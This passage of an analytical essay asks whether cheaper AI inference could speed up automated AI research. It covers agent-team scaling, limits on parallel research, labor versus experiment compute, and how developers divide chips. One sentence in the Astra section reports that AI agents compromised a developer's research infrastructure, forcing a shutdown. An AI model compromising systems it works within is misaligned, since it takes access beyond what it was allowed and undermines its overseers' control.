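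Agents that shared their findings did much better. A team of ten with a common forum averaged 79 points on this task, about what the formula gives for the best of 50 independent agents. Across all 12 tasks, the best of ten such teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents. But a single team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. Agents in a team copy each other's best solution, which helps a small team but can stop a large one from exploring. The results for large teams come from only one to five runs per size.

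On three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse than independent agents, because the workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't learn from each other directly.

A small team of agents that communicate can achieve more than the same number working independently. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Five communicating agents solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents and under 1% for a single agent. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents. On one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, but the team succeeded 65% of the time. However, the team used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, and the independent agents did better when the token budget was small.

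Communication helped because agents could tell which discoveries were real improvements. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where intermediate results are harder to rank, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Inference work usually has a clear score, such as tokens per second, so it should suit teams better than most research does.

None of these results gives a value for λ. Scores on many of the tasks have upper limits, and improvements get harder to find as a solution gets better, so a flat score could mean either that the agents repeated each other's work or that little was left to improve.

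### A ceiling on parallel research

In the standard growth equation, doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Trammell finds this implausible and replaces it in the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) with a limit:

effective research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that can usefully run in parallel)

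If current methods can use only 100,000 copies at once, an optimization that makes it possible to run 200,000 adds no research until the methods improve. Trammell compares this to a factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs side by side but can't shorten a run indefinitely. Researchers also need the results of one experiment to plan the next.

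The ceiling can rise as tools for dividing and combining work improve, and Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

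This weakens the usual argument from r, because under Trammell's model an r above 1 no longer shows that an explosion will happen on fixed inputs, although an r below 1 still rules one out. We can learn little about the ceiling from data on human researchers, because a shortage of researchers has probably limited progress more often than a shortage of ways to use them. AI may also start with a much higher ceiling than people, since new copies need no training period and can share code and experiment logs immediately.

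Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The experiment with 100 agents comes close to this. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks, which shows that better organization can raise the number of agents that can usefully work on a problem. But the experiment doesn't show how fast that number will grow, and Trammell's three outcomes differ in that growth rate.

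### Experiments as the scarce input

More copies can propose more ideas, but someone has to test them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" for progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

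If AI workers use a fifth of a developer's research compute and experiments use the rest, each worker has four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. When an optimization doubles the number of workers, each has half as much compute for experiments as before. How much this slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

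pace of progress = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labor and K is experiment compute, each equal to 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much labor matters relative to compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and the scarcer input limits progress.

Davidson works through the case with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 2^5. Progress can therefore become at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. The table gives the speed-up for smaller increases in labor, with experiment compute held fixed.

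| Increase in research labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The first doubling of labor speeds up progress by about the same amount in every column, so a developer could see good results from its first extra copies and still be close to the limit of what more copies can add. Duplicated work lowers the gain further. If twice as many copies do only 1.62 times as much work, progress becomes about 1.27 times as fast instead of 1.4 times.

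The −0.4 comes from an Epoch AI argument based on a study of US manufacturing. Davidson gives several reasons to distrust such estimates for AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers get smarter or think faster. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. That would leave a lot of room for early acceleration, but with a thousandfold increase in labor, the two ends of this range give results that differ by a factor of three.

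### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. If companies use much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, compute and labor can easily replace each other.

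On this basis, σ is 2.58, well above 1. With equal weights in the formula, ten times as much labor would then make progress about 4.6 times as fast on the same chips, and there would be no ceiling on the speedup from adding labor.

The second version counts experiments instead of chips. It assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, so it divides research compute by the compute used in those runs. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

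The conflict matters because the same serving optimization could speed up research a great deal or not at all. If σ is above 1, more copies can keep speeding up research, and whether the loop compounds depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1 and experiment compute stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a constant human staff could cause one. They consider this fairly implausible.

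The data are too weak to settle the matter. Headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from sources such as job postings. The biggest problem is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result so much.

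### Getting more from the same experiments

Better researchers can learn more from each experiment. They can choose more informative tests, stop failing runs early and predict some results without running anything. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

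The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experiment time than the best expert attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The advantage comes from better models rather than cheaper copies of the same model.

Another of the tests is closer to what cheaper inference could provide. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which reduced the experiment time it needed by an estimated factor of 1.38. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Based on the published costs, the extra thinking added roughly $140 to each run and saved about 11 hours on a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour, so it cost more than it saved. For an experiment on 1,000 chips, the same thinking would pay for itself if it saved four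 minutes.

These tasks are easier than much of real research because each can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' advantage fell by about half. They also measured experiments run one after another, so the 2.3 reflects less time on the same chip. It doesn't show that a developer could do the same research in the same time with fewer chips.

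A developer can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If algorithmic progress strictly depended on the number of these experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. However, small runs can miss gains that appear only at scale, such as much of the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers.

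Greenblatt made a related objection in a discussion of Davidson's post. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labor by only three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, labor should have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips were almost worthless, yet companies kept buying them. Davidson accepts this as an argument against a strongly negative ρ in the simple formula. The argument is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters, because their number has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

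The last reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI workers and also twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so a low σ would do little harm. This benefit disappears in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If the developer uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, near-frontier experiments have to grow too, so the number of experiments stays the same. A developer could keep experiments small by holding the ability of its largest model fixed for a while.

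### Which inference savings help

Few serving optimizations make both workers and experiments cheaper. Quantizing a finished model or improving its prefix cache lets the developer run more agents, but it doesn't reduce the cost of an experiment that trains a new model from scratch. It does reduce the cost of experiments that mostly run existing models, such as evaluations, tests of new agent software and the many attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Research on inference benefits too, since many of its tests are short. A better model architecture can make training experiments cheaper as well as agents.

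If experiments are the hard limit on research, a developer benefits most from cheaper inference by running the same number of agents and using the freed chips for experiments. The gain is small if agents use only a fifth of the research compute. Halving the compute each agent needs raises experiment compute from 80% of the total to 90%, an increase of one eighth. Even if agents needed no compute at all, experiment compute could grow by only a quarter.

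## Where the saved compute goes: research agents, training or customers

When a serving optimization frees some chips, they can run more research agents, but researchers also want them for experiments and training runs, and customers would pay for the extra output. The agent workforce therefore grows only as much as its share of the freed chips allows.

### A budget of 100 units

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, 10 to run research agents and 50 for training and experiments. An optimization then doubles inference efficiency. Assume for now that it doesn't help with training or experiments, which keep their 50 units.

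If lower prices lead customers to use exactly twice as much, serving them still takes 40 units. The agents keep their 10 units and get twice as much done. If customers use no more than before, serving them takes only 20 units, and the developer can give the other 20 to the agents. The agents then have 30 units, each doing twice as much as before, so they do six times as much work. That could mean six times as many agents, or the same number with six times as many tokens each.

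In general, if customers' use grows by a factor of g, agent work changes by a factor of 10 − 4g.

| Growth in customers' use | Units for customers | Units for agents | Agent work compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 6 times |
| 1.5 times | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 2 times | 40 | 10 | 2 times |
| 2.25 times | 45 | 5 | The same |
| 2.5 times | 50 | 0 | None |

If demand stays flat, four fifths of the added agent work comes from compute freed by serving customers more efficiently, and the developer can't repeat that gain for long. A second doubling of efficiency multiplies agent work by 2.7, and a third by 2.25. The factor approaches 2 because each doubling leaves less customer compute to take over. Flat demand would therefore give the loop a large one-time gain, but in the long run agent work would grow only as fast as efficiency.

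### What customers do with the savings

In its July 2026 post about GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity and that it looked forward to passing efficiency gains on to its customers. Its prices fit that aim. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost 80% less than the flagship, Sol.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects cheaper AI to increase total use. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), she cites the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes so many new uses worthwhile that total consumption rises. For example, Britain burned more coal after steam engines improved. In the budget above, a Jevons effect means g is larger than 2, so agent work less than doubles unless the developer cuts training or buys chips. Friar doesn't give a measurement of how strongly customers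 respond to lower prices.

Anthropic's sales suggest, as a rough estimate, that growing customer demand would use up all the compute saved on serving customers. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, while *The Price of Progress* estimates that inference gets 3.2 times cheaper. If Anthropic kept its prices the same, it would serve 4.4 times as much work, which would take about 1.4 times as much compute. If it lowered its prices, the same revenue would take even more compute.

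Revenue from customers can also fund research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference compute from August to December 2025. At that ratio, selling the output of 20 freed units of compute would earn enough to rent 30 more, before other costs. A developer might therefore get more research done by first using the freed compute to serve customers. But that takes longer and depends on new chips, so it isn't part of the loop that runs on fixed hardware.

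A single company could still lose customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to buying huge amounts of cloud computing, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic could give the idle chips to research agents at little extra cost, but it could also rent them out. For example, SpaceX develops its own models but became one of Anthropic's computing suppliers in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A long slump would also leave less money for research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company if demand falls short.

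Smaller gaps in demand occur every day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has capped customers' use during peak hours and schedules training around those hours to reduce costs. Research agents could use the off-peak hours too, as long as they don't need a person to answer them at night.

### How developers have divided their compute

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI and Anthropic split their spending, mostly from press reports. For OpenAI, the table subtracts Epoch AI's figures for research and development, which include training, from the total cloud spending in Epoch AI's documentation. The remainder for 2024 matches the reported inference spending that Epoch AI cites. The Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

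| | Research and training | Customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

OpenAI's split for 2025 is the least certain, because the $9 billion is a projection from earlier in the year. If the projection is about right, more than half of the additional spending in 2025 went to serving customers, even though inference was getting cheaper.

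Research still had the larger share at both companies. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving customers or training the models it released. Research agents can therefore draw on both the research budget and the budget for serving customers, while customers use only the latter.

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 suggest that a developer doesn't have to pass all its savings on to customers. In 2025, serving customers cost the company about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion to serve. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was only $8.9 billion. Each dollar of revenue must therefore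 have taken much less compute than before, either because inference got cheaper faster than prices fell or because customers paid more for better models. If serving customers cost half as much per dollar of revenue as in 2025, it accounted for about 55% of the expense.

Anthropic also has a strong reason to use the saved compute for research agents. Mowshowitz interprets its filing for a stock market listing to mean that automating AI research is the core of its business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

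None of these estimates shows research agents separately, but their share of OpenAI's compute is probably rising fast. The value of its researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*), and the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If efficiency doubles every seven months, cheaper inference can explain only a small part of that growth. Most of it must come from new chips, a larger share of the existing ones, or a switch to more expensive models, which raises the measured value because use is counted at list prices.

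Developers can't easily reassign some of the saved compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and this usage took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control such chips, in which case it can't reassign them to research. Specialized hardware also limits the choice. OpenAI has built an inference chip called Jalapeño, and capacity that an optimization frees on it could go to customers or research agents much more easily than to a conventional training run.

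### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. This was an unplanned test of how easily research compute moves. OpenAI reports that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

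These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 100 chips originally in use, the number running Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10, and the number running other models rose from about 75 to 88. Total use fell by only about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other work ready that could use the chips within days. OpenAI calls compute "valuable and flexible" and expects that chips affected by new controls will naturally be put to other uses in its research. This is encouraging for the feedback loop in one way, because a developer that wants more agents can provide the chips quickly. But research agents also have to compete with other waiting projects for every chip that an optimization frees.

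In an earlier disruption, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, and on July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. Compute for reinforcement learning instead dropped sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Chips can move quickly between projects only if their shared software keeps running.

Both episodes concern reinforcement learning at one company, and the data leave out customers. The episodes are good evidence that a developer can move compute between research projects, but little evidence of whether it would take compute from customers to run more research agents.

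### Faster inference also speeds up training

Cheaper inference helps reinforcement learning a lot, although the budget above was calculated as if it didn't help training. In this kind of training, the model tries each problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes its attempts, called rollouts, one token at a time, as it does when answering a customer. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth is the main limit on generating rollouts too.

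Generating these attempts often takes up most of the training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that it took at least half for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% across four training methods. Longer answers raise the share. *SortedRL* reports that generation uses 70% of the computing resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long. With the same limit, *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and over 95% when answers could reach 32,000 tokens or more. *APRIL* (2025) reports that over 90% is typical.

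Under Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of generation makes reinforcement learning 1.3 times as fast if generation takes up 50% of the training time, 1.5 times at 70% and 1.9 times at 95%.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 units for training and experiments go to reinforcement learning, and that 70% of those, or 14 units, go to generation. Doubling inference efficiency then frees 7 units within the training budget. The developer can use them to train the next model for longer or to finish training it sooner. More efficient inference can therefore lead to better AI workers as well as more of them, even with the same number of chips.

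Not every serving optimization carries over to training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens during generation have to match those the training software computes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the probabilities during generation, so a quantized copy that works well as an agent may cause problems in training.

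In the simplest setup, the longest answers also delay training, because the parameters can't change until the last answer is finished, and chips that finish early sit idle. Speculative decoding is especially useful here because it generates each answer faster, which shortens the wait in a way that fitting more answers on each chip doesn't. A model often gives similar answers to the same question in successive rounds of training, so *SRT* uses the old answers as drafts for the new ones.

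Generation's share of training compute may grow further as developers train models on long agent tasks, which need even longer attempts. That would make it harder to tell from a developer's accounts how much compute goes to AI labor, because chips do the same kind of work when they generate text for reinforcement learning as when they run research agents. Developers use the reinforcement learning output to improve a model instead of using it directly in research.

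### More workers or a better model

With flat demand, the developer in the example has 20 freed units of compute to reallocate. If all of them go to agents, agent work rises sixfold. If they go to training and experiments instead, agent work still doubles, and compute for training and experiments rises 40%, from 50 units to 70.

Research agents produce results much sooner than training does. The developer can start them within days, while a large training run can take three months or more. In three months, the 20 extra units would do as much agent work as the original 10-unit workforce did in a year. A 40% larger training budget is modest by comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of leading training runs at about 4.5-fold a year, so a 40% increase is less than three months of ordinary growth.

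Past AI progress may also make training look more promising than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that training efficiency rose about threefold a year, on top of the 4.5-fold growth in compute. Without new chips, only the efficiency gains would continue, and they account for a little over 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

The developer also has to decide whether its researchers should work on cheaper inference or more efficient training. Greenblatt guesses that making an existing level of ability cheaper to run is somewhat easier than making leading training runs more efficient. Greenblatt estimates that the effort that doubles training efficiency could instead cut inference costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. That cut would double research output, after allowing for duplicated work and the higher speed of smaller models. If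 doubling training efficiency also doubles research labor, as Chan and colleagues assume, the two routes would give the same gain.

Greenblatt is very unsure about the exponent and considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. Across that range, the same effort would multiply research output by between 1.3 and 3 through cheaper inference, so either route could be better.

The share of research that AI can do matters more. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute, gives a rough comparison of uses for the 20 freed units. The table assumes that experiments get 40% more compute if the units don't go to agents. It leaves out the benefit of a better model.

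| Use of the 20 units | AI does all the research | Agents match 200 people, alongside 1,000 human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents | 2.7 times the old pace | 1.4 times |
| Training and experiments | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

When AI does all the research, giving the saved compute to agents is clearly better than using it for training. When people still do most of the research, the two options are close, and duplicated work brings them closer. If labor is raised to the power of 0.7 before it enters the formula, the results in the right-hand column are 1.26 and 1.23. Even a small benefit from a better model would then make training the better choice.

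If extra labor can't make up for scarce experiments at all, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the 20 units should go to experiments in both cases.

A developer therefore has the strongest case for running more agents when its models can already do nearly all of the work, experiments need few chips, and the agents can divide the work without too much duplication. If the models still lack an important skill, such as choosing research directions, training is likely to be worth the wait, because even six times as many agents wouldn't supply that skill.

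Research on inference meets these conditions better than most AI research. A developer could therefore use the saved compute to run agents in inference research and for training in other areas of AI research, then move chips between the two as the easy optimizations run out.
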